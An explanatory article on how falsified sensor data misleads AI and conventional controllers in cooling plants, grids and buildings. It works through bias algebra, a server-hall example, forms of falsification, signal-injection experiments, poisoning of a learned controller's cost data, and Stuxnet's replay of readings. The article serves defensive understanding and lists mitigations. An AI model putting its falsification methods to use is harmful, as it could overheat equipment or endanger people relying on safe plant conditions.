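# Falsified sensor data and AI controllers that adjust physical setpoints

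## How does an AI controller use sensor readings to choose setpoints?

Automatic controllers in buildings, data centres and industrial plants adjust equipment in response to sensor readings, to keep temperatures, pressures and flows at the levels operators want. Since the mid-2010s, engineers have handed part of this work to AI controllers, which use a learned component to choose equipment settings from the readings. Some of the best-documented AI controllers run cooling systems. Like any feedback system, an AI controller depends on its sensor readings. If someone falsifies them, the controller can issue commands that are authorised, within limits and right for the reported conditions, but harmful in the real ones.

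### The control loop and the layer above it

An air-handling unit, for example, blows cooled air into part of a building. The process is the air and the cold coil it passes over. A sensor in the duct reports the air's temperature (the reading). A local controller, a conventional device near the equipment, compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value, which might be 15 °C. It then moves an actuator, here the valve that lets chilled water into the coil. If the reading is 17 °C, the controller opens the valve further, and the extra chilled water cools the air and lowers the next reading. As the reading nears 15 °C, the controller starts to close the valve.

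Many local controllers use proportional-integral control. Write $y_t$ for the reading at time $t$, $r$ for the setpoint and $e_t = y_t - r$ for the error. The command to a cooling valve is then

$$u_t = K_p e_t + K_i \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau$$

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small, persistent error keeps moving the valve until the reading reaches the setpoint. Engineers choose the gains $K_p$ and $K_i$, often only once. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary building practice as tuning the loop at commissioning.

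A supervisory layer chooses the setpoints that local controllers track. In a large building, its decisions include how cold the chilled water should be and how many pumps should run. In a chiller plant, the central installation that cools a building's water, a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations usually switches equipment on and off and sets the setpoints (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

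Good setpoints for a cooling plant are hard to write down as rules because a change that helps one machine can make another use more power. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move heat from the building's water to a separate loop of condenser water, which outdoor cooling towers then cool. A lower condenser-water setpoint makes the towers use more power but lets the chillers run more efficiently. The best balance depends on the weather, the building's load and the equipment in use. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the rules held the condenser-water setpoint constant, while the AI controller chose lower values on average and the plant used less power in total.

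An AI controller usually takes over this supervisory job and leaves the local controllers in place. Every few minutes it receives a set of readings and sends setpoints to the local controllers, which do the faster work of tracking them.

### A learned predictor with an optimiser

Google's data-centre cooling works by prediction and search. As Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe it, a cloud service collects a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Deep neural networks take the snapshot together with a possible combination of actions and predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow. The service selects the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints, and the data centre's own control system checks the choice before carrying it out. In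 symbols, with $y$ for the snapshot, $a$ for an action, $\hat{E}$ for predicted energy use and $\hat{c}$ for a predicted temperature with limit $L$, the service looks for

$$\min_a \hat{E}(y, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{c}(y, a) \le L$$

In 2016 the system only recommended changes, and operators made them by hand. Operators found this took too much effort, and by 2018 Google had given the system direct control in several data centres. Gamble and Gao report average savings of around 30% in energy input per unit of cooling, compared with the period before AI control. The savings were 12% when autonomous control began nine months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and other changes at the sites could account for some of the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that an earlier Google claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy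 drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

The predictor can be a linear model instead of a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for a large commercial data centre that learned such a model of the hall by trying random but safe adjustments. It then used model-predictive control, which plans ahead with a model and replans as new readings arrive. The controller read air pressures and temperatures around the cooling units and adjusted actuator positions (fan speeds and valve openings) rather than setpoints.

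### A reinforcement-learning policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the program receives information called an observation. In the trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a maker of building control systems, each observation consisted of 50 values, such as temperatures, water flow and equipment status, which the engineers had selected from 176 available measurements. The program then outputs an action, which in these trials had 12 components, including chiller temperatures, condenser-water flow and the number of pumps to run. The program also receives a reward for each step, which Luo and colleagues set to the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. During training, the program searches for the policy with the highest expected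 total reward, subject to limits on the actions and on future readings.

Luo and colleagues' program chooses setpoints by comparing the predicted results of possible actions, rather than using one network trained to turn readings directly into setpoints. At each step, it generates up to about 100,000 permitted actions. Ten neural networks predict the energy use that would follow each action over the next 15 minutes, along with the values of 24 constraints on the readings. The program discards an action if its predictions, plus a margin that widens when the networks disagree, cross a limit. It usually takes the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of steps, it tries another promising action to learn from the result. The networks retrain every day on the data collected so far.

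This is close to Google's method, and Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. The boundary between reinforcement learning and predictive control is partly subjective. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but will not count Google's data-centre system without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. The label hardly matters for the problem of falsified data, since both systems base their predictions on the current readings.

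The Trane trials' results are better supported than Google's 2018 figure. The trials took place at a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months. The analysts excluded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. The AI controller saved about 9% and 13% at the two sites, compared with rules that engineers had already retuned for the project. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines ran near capacity and there was less to optimise. Both tests ran in the milder months between seasons, so neither figure is a reliable year-round average.

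The hotel cooling system that Ali and colleagues built is a purer case of a learned policy. A neural network takes 21 values for each cooling unit, including temperatures, humidity, valve position and weather, together with a summary of the last twenty steps. It outputs how far to open the chilled-water valve, from 0 to 100%. The policy would do the local controller's job itself instead of giving it a new setpoint to track.

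The controller's reward combines comfort, energy use and a penalty for moving the valve too much. Ali and colleagues did not reward consumption below the energy target, because a policy could otherwise earn reward by keeping the valve shut while the rooms grew hot.

The system has not yet controlled any equipment. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow on 104 units in one hotel, where it computes advice from live readings and the software logs that advice while the existing controls run the equipment. The early results are mixed. The advised valve opening rises with room temperature, as it should, with a correlation of 0.55. On fan-coil units, the small units that serve single rooms, the advice tends to jump between extremes, and the policy had never trained on units of that type. Ali and colleagues claim no measured gain in comfort or energy, and they say that only a pilot with real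 control could establish one. They cannot yet compute the energy result because a meter is awaiting repair.

### A language-model agent

A language model can also work in the supervisory layer. It takes sensor readings as text or images, along with manuals and occupants' requests, and outputs settings for a person to approve or for the building to apply. It is attractive because it can combine material that a numerical controller cannot use. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Office-in-the-Loop, which issued setpoints in a real office based on overhead heat maps, sensor data and comments from the people working there.

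That office is an exception. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and only four reached pilot level, two of which report on the same Office-in-the-Loop programme. None described sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 relied on simulation. One obstacle is that these agents take seconds to minutes per cycle, which is too slow for fast equipment loops. For the near term, Neubauer and colleagues prefer a design in which the language model recommends setpoints and a physics-based model must approve them before they reach the plant.

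Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, use only simulation to show how a language model might learn to choose setpoints. They built a test environment on a detailed simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and trained reinforcement-learning policies to set coolant temperatures, flow rates and cooling-tower targets. They then fine-tuned a language model on records of those policies' decisions so that it could imitate the policies and explain its choices.

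### Which controllers run real equipment

Learned predictors and reinforcement-learning policies control working plant at only a few publicly documented sites, and most of the figures come from the companies involved. Google's system is one example. For another, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites 2025 work by Zhan and colleagues that reported savings of 14–21% from a reinforcement-learning controller in a production data centre.

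Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data centres, announced the largest recent expansion of this kind of control. It says its reinforcement-learning agent sends setpoints to the units that pump coolant to racks of AI chips. After tests in live production environments, Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are extending the agent across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. A conventional loop waits for the coolant to warm up, which Phaidra says takes three to five minutes. The agent responds to the racks' power draw instead. Phaidra claims that it responds in under ten seconds and that temperature overshoots are 75% to 80% smaller than under a well-tuned conventional controller. I have no independent measurements to compare with these figures.

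The controller responds quickly, but it sends the command before any temperature reading can confirm that heat is coming.

Other industrial projects are at an earlier stage. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports a pilot of Honeywell's Forge Cognition platform at NVIDIA's Voyager campus. The platform's AI agents coordinate actions across existing building systems. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a trial, starting in July, that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts the cooling to match.

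Research papers rely even more on simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while five had reached physical hardware or a production facility. One person coded the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are rough, but some miscoding would not erase the imbalance.

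### Readings in place of the process

All of these controllers depend on sensor readings that reflect the plant's true condition. Let $x_t$ be that condition and $y_t$ the readings. The policy computes its action from $y_t$, so $x_t$ affects the action only through the sensors. Luo and colleagues note that they use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, as is common in reinforcement learning. This is harmless as long as the sensors are accurate.

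Besides choosing setpoints, the controller uses sensor readings to check whether it is meeting its limits and to measure its success. When operators want supply water no warmer than 45 °F (about 7 °C), the software represents that requirement as a limit on the value of one particular sensor. The reward is calculated from energy meter readings, and the daily retraining uses the same stream of measurements.

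In the Trane trials, a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply-water sensor nearby, although the two should have roughly agreed. When the chiller's setpoint was 45 °F, the main sensor read 43 °F. The AI controller learned to send a setpoint of 47 °F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly the 45 °F limit and saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. But the two readings alone could not show which sensor was accurate. If it was the chiller's, the water was actually at 47 °F while the software recorded compliance.

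## How does a false reading produce a harmful command that looks normal?

The chiller sensor was miscalibrated by accident, but deliberately shifting a reading has the same effect. The controller brings the reading to its target, while the actual process settles at a different value. In an ordinary loop with integral action, one line of algebra gives the size of this error.

### A biased sensor in an ordinary loop

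Suppose a sensor adds a constant $b$ to the true value, so that $y_t = x_t + b$. Because of the integral term, the loop can come to rest only when $y$ equals the setpoint $r$, which means

$$x = r - b$$

If the sensor reads too high, the true value ends up too low by the same amount, and vice versa. For example, if a room has a setpoint of 22 °C and its sensor reads 3 °C low ($b = -3$), the controller cuts the cooling until the sensor reads 22 °C. By then, the room is at 25 °C, but the operator sees a reading exactly on target.

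The gains $K_p$ and $K_i$ do not appear in the result, so better tuning would not help. The result assumes a constant offset, a stable loop and equipment with enough capacity to move the process that far.

*From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025) simulates the same effect on an electricity grid. A conventional controller with integral action charges and discharges a battery to hold a city's grid at 50 Hz. When the researchers added 0.2 Hz to the frequency reading, the grid settled at 49.8 Hz, as the formula predicts. Their grid model crudely makes frequency proportional to production divided by consumption, but the settling value comes from the integral action and hardly depends on the model.

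Another test added a constant 1 MW, half the battery's maximum power, to the power requested from it. The frequency briefly left 50 Hz and then returned, because the frequency reading was still accurate and the controller could cancel the disturbance. Feedback can correct a constant error in the command because the sensor measures the error's effect on the frequency, but the controller has no such measurement for an error in the sensor itself.

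### A server hall with a false load reading

An AI controller in the supervisory layer chooses the setpoint, so a false reading can give the local controller the wrong target. Consider a simplified server hall. Air enters at the supply-air setpoint $s$, the servers add heat at a rate $Q$, and the hall settles at temperature $x$. The airflow is fixed, and every 10 kW of heat warms the air by 1 K, so $G = 10$ kW/K and

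$$x = s + \frac{Q}{G}$$

The hall must stay below 27 °C. Warmer supply air takes less energy to produce, but the AI controller keeps a 2 K margin by picking the setpoint at which it predicts a hall temperature of 25 °C. It may choose any value from 14 to 22 °C. Within that range, it picks $s = 25 - \hat{Q}/G$, where $\hat{Q}$ is the reported load.

When the load is 100 kW and the report is accurate, the AI controller picks 15 °C and the hall settles at 25 °C. If the reported load is 60 kW but the servers still give off 100 kW, the AI controller picks 19 °C and again predicts 25 °C. The local controller works correctly and delivers air at 19 °C, so the hall settles at 19 + 10 = 29 °C, 2 K above its limit.

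Putting the controller's choice into the equation for the hall gives the general case:

$$x = 25 + \frac{Q - \hat{Q}}{G}$$

Each 10 kW missing from the reported load makes the hall 1 K warmer, and a shortfall of 20 kW uses up the margin. The permitted range of setpoints limits the damage. Even a reported load of zero could not raise the setpoint above 22 °C, so a hall with a true load of 100 kW would get no warmer than 32 °C.

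A lower ceiling that kept the setpoint below 17 °C would hold the hall under 27 °C at 100 kW, whatever load the meter reported. But it would also rule out 19 °C when the load really was 60 kW, where 19 °C is the right choice and saves energy. Over-reporting the load is less dangerous here. If the true load were 60 kW and the meter reported 100 kW, the controller would pick 15 °C and the hall would sit at 21 °C, which is safe but wastes energy.

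Naug and colleagues tested learned policies in detailed simulations of supercomputer cooling. The policies allocated cooling according to the heat load of each group of servers, while a rule-based controller directed cooling to groups that were idle or lightly loaded. If false readings made a busy group appear idle, a learned policy could respond by reducing cooling that the group needed.

### Why ordinary checks pass the command

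The command that overheats the hall is "set the supply air to 19 °C". Checks on the sender and its authorisation confirm that the command came from the AI controller and that the controller may change this setpoint. The value lies within the range of 14 to 22 °C. An auditor who feeds the logged readings back through the policy gets 19 °C again, so the software worked as designed. The value is also a normal one for the hall, which runs at 19 °C whenever the load is 60 kW.

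Stricter versions of these checks would not help. If the controller receives the same readings, including a load of 60 kW, on an evening when the true load is 60 kW and on another when it is 100 kW, it sends the same command both times. Any check that uses only those readings and that command must give the same result on both evenings, so a rule that blocked the harmful command would also block the correct one. To separate the two cases, a check needs other evidence that depends on the real load. A thermometer in the hall that has not been tampered with would be enough, because on the 100 kW evening it would read 29 °C instead of the 25 °C the model predicts.

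The constraints inside a controller have a similar gap. In his account of the Trane trials, Rawat explains that a policy can be built to guarantee limits on its actions, but can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within limits. The server hall's controller can keep its setpoint between 14 and 22 °C even if every sensor is wrong, but it relies on the falsified load to predict whether the hall will stay below 27 °C.

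The same problem affects the handover to a simpler scheme. Rawat says the Trane agent returns control to the building's rule-based program when none of its available actions is safe. In the server hall, the predicted temperature is a comfortable 25 °C, so such a rule would not trigger the handover.

Feedback can also hide the evidence of a false reading. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work on biased temperature sensors in which the control loop masks the signs of a fault or moves them elsewhere. In the room with the sensor that reads 3 K low, the temperature record looks perfect. The room uses less cooling than it should for the weather, but an operator who watches only temperatures would miss this sign of the fault.

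### Forms of falsification

Researchers usually classify false readings by how they relate to the true value. In the table, $v_t$ is the true value of the measured quantity. The last column shows how each type could make a 100 kW load in the server hall appear as 60 kW.

| Form | Reading | Example in the server hall |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | $y_t = v_t + b$ | The meter reports 40 kW too little at every load |
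| Scaling | $y_t = k v_t$ | The meter reports 60% of the load |
| Gradual change | $y_t = v_t + ct$ | The reported load falls behind the true load by 1 kW an hour for 40 hours |
| Frozen value | $y_t = \text{constant}$ | A night-time value of 60 kW stays in place through the day |
| Replay | $y_t = v_{t-T}$ | The controller receives last night's readings as today's |

All of them lead to the same command once the reported load reaches 60 kW, but they behave differently over time.

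Scaling a reading acts like adding an offset that grows with the true value. When Öhrström and colleagues multiplied the frequency reading by 1.002, the grid settled at about 49.9 Hz, because 49.9 × 1.002 is close to 50. A gradual change starts as an error too small to notice. In their simulation, increasing the error in the reading by 0.001 Hz every second eventually moved the grid's frequency outside its normal band of 49.9 to 50.1 Hz.

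A frozen value removes the feedback because the reading no longer responds to anything the controller does. In *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) simulated a building with a room setpoint of 22 °C and replaced the room reading with a constant 22.005 °C. An occupant could not feel a difference that small, but cooling the room cannot change the false reading, so a loop with integral action would keep adding cooling until the equipment reached its limit.

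A reading can also freeze because updates stop arriving. Industrial controllers commonly keep using the last value they received, as Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues explain in *CPS* (2014). In their simulated chemical plant, old readings could lead the controller to drive the process into an unsafe state, although at most moments the effect was limited. The outcome depends on how far the held value was from the setpoint and on what the process did next.

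Replay is harder to spot by eye because the readings were once genuine and have realistic fluctuations. Öhrström and colleagues recorded 100 seconds of frequency readings while electricity consumption was falling, then fed them to the controller as current readings while consumption was rising. The controller kept receiving values near 50 Hz as the true frequency moved away. When the replay ended, the controller received the true frequency again and brought it back to 50 Hz.

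The literature also covers random noise, sine waves and isolated pulses. Some of these have little effect. In the same grid simulation, a pulse of 2 Hz in every twentieth reading pushed the frequency out of its normal band only briefly, and the controller recovered each time. Larger or more frequent pulses could prevent recovery.

Most of these simple forms ignore how the plant behaves and how its operators look for trouble. For that reason, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control* (Shereen, Kazari and Dán) treats them as a weak test of grid security, and says existing detectors can find them very effectively. A more capable adversary would fit the false readings to the plant. *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (Lakshminarayana, Karachiwala and colleagues) studies sequences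 of small false voltage readings that gradually lead a conventional grid controller towards a poor or even unsafe state.

### Kinds of harm

The most serious harm is an unsafe physical condition. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated chemical reactor controlled by ordinary proportional-integral loops. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa and could explode or suffer damage above 3,000 kPa. When the false pressure reading dropped to the lowest value the sensor could report, the controller closed down the purge valve, which lets gas out, to raise the pressure. This was the correct response to low pressure, but the true pressure passed 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours.

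False readings from two other sensors, which measured product flow and purge gas composition, never made the reactor unsafe. A 20-hour loss of readings did not make it unsafe either. In 20 runs in which the controller kept using the last value, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. This fits the finding of Krotofil and colleagues that old readings usually have a limited effect, though the 20 runs may not have included the worst moment to lose the readings.

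The slow rise in pressure would also have given the operators a chance to step in. Other processes leave less time. Krotofil and colleagues roughly estimate that a chemical reactor takes minutes to burst and a motor takes hours to burn out.

A false reading can waste feedstock without creating danger. The purge gas in the simulated reactor carries away unreacted feedstock, which Cárdenas and colleagues count as an operating cost. If the pressure reading were too high instead of too low, the controller would open the valve further and vent more feedstock. The lower pressure would make the plant safer, but each tonne of product would cost more.

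Equipment wears out faster when a controller makes adjustments that the process doesn't need. In the simulation by Öhrström and colleagues, delaying the frequency readings by four seconds made the grid's frequency oscillate more and more widely, because the battery was responding to conditions that had already passed. Noise in the readings could also cause oscillations. Repeated swings shorten the life of batteries, valves and motors, even if the average stays on target.

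On a larger grid, controllers set the output of whole power stations from readings of frequency and power flow. Shereen and colleagues describe how false readings could cause these controllers to send generators the wrong commands. The resulting imbalance can damage generators, force operators to cut off some customers or, at worst, black out a country.

In buildings, the usual harm is wasted energy and lost comfort. Cash and colleagues simulated a hot July day in Florida on which cooling used 1,303.70 kWh over 12 hours with unaltered readings. The fans, pump and chiller used significantly more energy when the researchers added 1 °C to the room temperature reading, and also when they held the reading at 22.005 °C. Nothing broke, and a manager might have blamed the weather for the higher bill.

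False occupancy counts can send air to the wrong rooms. *BIoTA Control-Aware Attack Analytics for Building Internet of Things* (2021) analysed a case where the counts were 17 people too high in one zone and 17 too low in another. The building's energy use over ten minutes rose from 79.69 to 82.23 kWh, about 3%, at a cost of three cents. In another case, the entrance received 66% more air than it needed while a laboratory got about a quarter of its proper airflow. The laboratory's poor ventilation matters more than the added energy cost because stale air affects the people who work there.

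Some buildings also earn money by adjusting their electricity use to help the grid. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) models an offset on a building's temperature sensors and shows how this makes the cooling system's power use deviate from its target profile. The rooms may stay comfortable while the building fails to deliver the grid service.

### Does AI control make this worse?

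None of these harms requires AI. The reactor, the battery and the power stations all had conventional controllers that acted on false readings. An engineer could program the server hall's policy as a fixed rule, and the hall would still reach 29 °C.

The AI controller saves energy by making the setpoint depend on the load, but this dependence also lets a false load report overheat the hall. A constant setpoint of 15 °C would waste energy at light loads, but a false report would not affect it because the control scheme would not use the report. If the controller targeted 26.5 °C instead of 25 °C, the margin would shrink to 0.5 K, and an error of 5 kW would be enough to use it up.

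Luo and colleagues saw both tendencies in the Trane trials, where the AI controller varied a setpoint that the rules had held constant and pushed the supply water to its limit.

Still, companies ran plant close to its limits long before they had AI. The simulated reactor has an entirely conventional controller, and it is cheapest to run with the pressure as close as possible to 3,000 kPa. Wasteful control does not guarantee a useful margin either. The rule-based controller that Naug and colleagues tested overcooled idle servers but let temperatures elsewhere leave their permitted range. The danger from a false reading depends on how strongly it affects the commands and how much room for error the designer has left. An AI controller can have a wide margin if its owner accepts a smaller saving.

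Using many inputs can help a controller, but any of the 50 measurements that the Trane controller used could be false. A learned policy may also rely on a reading that a human designer would have thought irrelevant and left unprotected.

But readings from one plant must be consistent with each other. In the server hall, the load, the supply temperature and the hall temperature must satisfy $x = s + Q/G$, so falsifying only the load reading makes it inconsistent with the measured temperatures. A loop with a single sensor has no other reading to compare. The extra readings help only if someone builds a check that uses them, because training a policy to save energy does not specifically reward testing whether its inputs agree.

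Designers can also limit how much a learned component responds to bad data. In the hotel system of Ali and colleagues, the forecaster has a provable bound on the influence of any single corrupt reading, and a separate safety envelope restricts the controller. The system therefore has more protection than a plain proportional-integral loop. But a bound on one reading does not by itself limit the effect of a long run of false readings, such as a constant offset.

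Learned controllers are harder to inspect. An engineer can work out $r - b$ on paper, or calculate that the server hall's setpoint changes by 0.1 K for every kilowatt of reported load. No comparable formula describes the Trane controller's ten neural networks. Their response to a false reading might be small over most of its range and abrupt somewhere in the middle, and engineers have to find out by testing. Conventional plants with several interacting loops can also be hard to analyze. Cárdenas and colleagues needed simulations to establish that the pressure sensor should be protected first.

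When a controller learns from its data, false data can change its policy as well as its next command. In *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, Huang and Zhu (2022) falsified the cost signals that a simulated controller learned from. A change of 2.296% in the cost data was enough to teach it a policy that steered a vehicle to a dangerous position.

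A proportional-integral loop with fixed gains has no training data to corrupt. In the simulated reactor, the plant returned to its steady state once the false readings of gas composition stopped. But a policy learned from false data stays in place after the readings become accurate again, until it is replaced or retrained on enough good data. The Trane controller retrained daily, so false readings could have had a lasting effect of this kind.

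Huang and Zhu also prove that the danger has limits. A small falsification of the cost parameters can change the learned policy only by a bounded amount, and no falsification of the costs can produce certain harmful policies.

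## Where can readings be falsified, and has it happened?

In the server hall, the AI controller received a load reading of 60 kW while the servers gave off 100 kW of heat. Someone could introduce such an error at several points between the servers and the controller. A sensor turns a physical quantity into a weak electrical signal, which a circuit amplifies and digitises. Settings determine how the result is converted into kilowatts or degrees, and a network carries the reading through gateways and databases to the controller. Weather forecasts and electricity prices come from outside the site and bypass most of these steps.

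### At the sensor

Changing the sensor's surroundings takes the least skill. *SoK*, a 2020 review of sensor security by Yan, Shin and colleagues, gives the example of someone heating a thermocouple with a hairdryer. The thermocouple correctly measures the temperature beside it, but that no longer matches the rest of the room, so a more accurate sensor wouldn't help. The person only has to reach the sensor, and in an office almost anyone can. A locked cover would help, as would a second sensor far enough away that the same trick wouldn't affect both.

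Interfering with the sensor's electronics takes more knowledge but no contact. Researchers have used sound, light and radio waves to produce false readings in devices as different as drone gyroscopes and microphones. Yan and colleagues trace the weakness to a "chain of blind trust", in which each component processes whatever signal arrives as if it were valid. They model component $i$ as a function of its input signal $x_i$ and noise $n_i$:

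$$x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i, n_i)$$

An attack adds a term $a_i$ to the noise $n_i$. Engineers already design sensors to tolerate $n_i$, which is undirected, but an adversary chooses $a_i$ to move the final reading in a particular direction. In this model, an attack usually needs several steps to work in sequence, so a designer can stop it by blocking one of them.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, extend the analysis to a sensor's power supply and communication cable, which can also let interference in. They also consider the larger system, where feedback control tends to smooth out rapid disturbances but not a steady offset like that of the biased room sensor. Combining several sensors helps unless one of them dominates the result. In one study they cite, false satellite-positioning signals could take over a self-driving system's position estimate when its other sensors were uncertain.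 A learned controller with 50 inputs could have the same weakness if its output depends mainly on one of them.

### What experiments on temperature sensors found

Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019) ran the experiments closest to the subject of cooling and heating. In *Trick or Heat?*, they directed radio interference at a newborn incubator, laboratory ovens and chambers, 3D printers and small temperature controllers, without touching the equipment or altering its software. All of these devices used conventional control.

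The incubator heats its cabin to keep the infant's skin at a preset temperature. When the researchers made the skin reading too low, the incubator heated the cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When they made it too high, the cabin cooled from 36 °C to below 32 °C in around half an hour, and eventually to 29 °C, about the temperature of the laboratory. No temperature alarm sounded in either case. Nurses usually take a newborn's temperature by hand every four hours, so they could easily miss changes this fast.

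One of the incubator's alarms compares the skin reading with the preset value, so it depended on the reading that the researchers had falsified. Another uses a separate air sensor and sounds above 38.5 °C, which limited how far anyone could heat the cabin unnoticed. The incubator had no matching alarm for cold air, and the cabin cooled almost to the temperature of its surroundings.

A second sensor gave less protection in another test. A metal thermal chamber had two thermocouples in different places, one behind an internal panel, and the interference shifted both readings in a similar way. A check that compared them would have found them in agreement. Xiao and colleagues likewise warn that redundant sensors do not help against interference that travels through their shared wiring. Falsifying both readings at once is harder when the sensors have different designs, because interference that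 affects one may not affect the other.

The effects varied widely between devices. One kind of interference made the 3D printers report a disconnected part, which an operator would notice. Another kind made one printer model read 10 °C too high with no error message. The reading on one of the small temperature controllers rose by as much as 32.9 °C.

These results show that the attack is physically possible, but they are much weaker evidence that it is practical in a working plant. Tu and colleagues worked from within a few metres and assumed that an adversary could at first watch the display or indicator lights. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference and found that many were close-range demonstrations whose long-range use was speculative. Almost all attempts to push a signal to a chosen value assumed that the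 attacker could observe the result directly. Small changes in distance or angle could also spoil the effect, though this matters less for a chiller's temperature sensor, which is fixed in place, than for a sensor on a car. A wall does not necessarily prevent the attack, since Tu and colleagues lowered the incubator's skin temperature reading by 4.5 °C from the next room.

Manufacturers can make an attack harder by shielding the electronics and filtering out unwanted signals, but Tu and colleagues found that interference could still enter shielded equipment through gaps between panels and through the control panel. Jiang and colleagues rate shielding and filtering as weak defences against a well-equipped adversary. They rate optical fibre much higher because it replaces the electrical cable that picks up the interference, though refitting a plant with it is expensive. Most of the defences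 in the studies they reviewed had little or no experimental testing.

### Between the sensor and the controller

Once the signal is digital, a setting usually converts it into engineering units. If $q$ is the digitised signal, the reading is roughly

$$y = g q + h$$

where $g$ is a scale factor and $h$ an offset that a technician enters during installation or calibration. Changing $h$ gives the constant offset from the previous section, and changing $g$ gives the scaling. The sensor and the network both work correctly, and the false reading is as smooth as the true one.

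An adversary needs access to the instrument's settings or the controller's configuration, which a maintenance contractor may legitimately have. Operators can protect against this by restricting and logging changes, keeping a copy of the settings from commissioning, and periodically comparing the sensor with a trusted instrument. The comparison also catches honest mistakes, including a wrong factor entered during commissioning, which restoring the saved settings would not correct.

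Readings can also be falsified on the network. Many older building and industrial protocols do not verify who sent a reading, so someone with access to the network may be able to alter a message or replay an old one. Owners can separate the control network from office and public networks, and message authentication lets the receiver detect changes made in transit.

However, authentication protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". If a hairdryer heated a sensor that signs its messages, the sensor would send a properly signed message with the wrong room temperature.

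Gateways and data stores matter more to an AI controller than to a local one. A local controller often has its sensor wired directly to it, while a supervisory controller works from copies that other computers have collected, as Google's cloud service does. Someone with the right account on one of these computers could change many readings at once, possibly remotely. If the local controller still has the correct value, comparing it with the altered copy would reveal the change. An adversary could also alter the stored history that a controller retrains on. Owners can limit which accounts may write to the store and keep a separate record that nobody can overwrite.

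An attacker can falsify an outside feed, such as a weather forecast or electricity price, without access to the plant, needing only access to the provider or the connection to it. Suppose a controller cools a building overnight, when electricity is cheap, by an amount that depends on the next day's forecast. If the false forecast is 22 °C and the day reaches 32 °C, the building may run short of cooling in the afternoon. An outdoor thermometer measures only current weather, so detecting the error overnight requires a forecast from a second provider that does not draw on the same source. A false electricity price is less likely to endanger anything by itself, but it can make the controller run equipment at the most expensive hours. The owner can limit both risks by capping how far an outside feed may move a setpoint.

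### What attackers have done to working plant

Accounts of industrial attacks often conflate three acts: falsifying the display that operators watch, falsifying the input that a controller acts on, and changing the commands directly, usually by rewriting the control program. Only falsifying the input misleads the controller in the way described in the server hall example.

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, involved all three. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) concludes that Stuxnet's final goal was to reprogram the plant's programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that operate equipment, and to hide the changes from operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses what Stuxnet's creators were trying to achieve.

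The attack code placed itself between the legitimate control program and the electrical signals going to and from the equipment. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop once the attack began, so the control room screens showed old readings. A computer scientist interviewed in Communications of the ACM calls this an "interface illusion".

Stuxnet replayed false readings in a real industrial plant, to both the operators and the legitimate control program. The attack code sent the harmful commands itself, rather than using the false readings to make the legitimate program choose them. The replay kept the operators and the ordinary control logic from responding. Stuxnet shows that replay can work against a real plant, but not how often false readings alone could make a controller cause damage.

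The more recent evidence comes from the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory that seven US government bodies issued on 7 April and updated on 22 July. It describes a group that had disrupted controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March. The group reached controllers exposed to the internet, altered or deleted parts of their project files (the control program and its configuration), and manipulated the data on operators' displays. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

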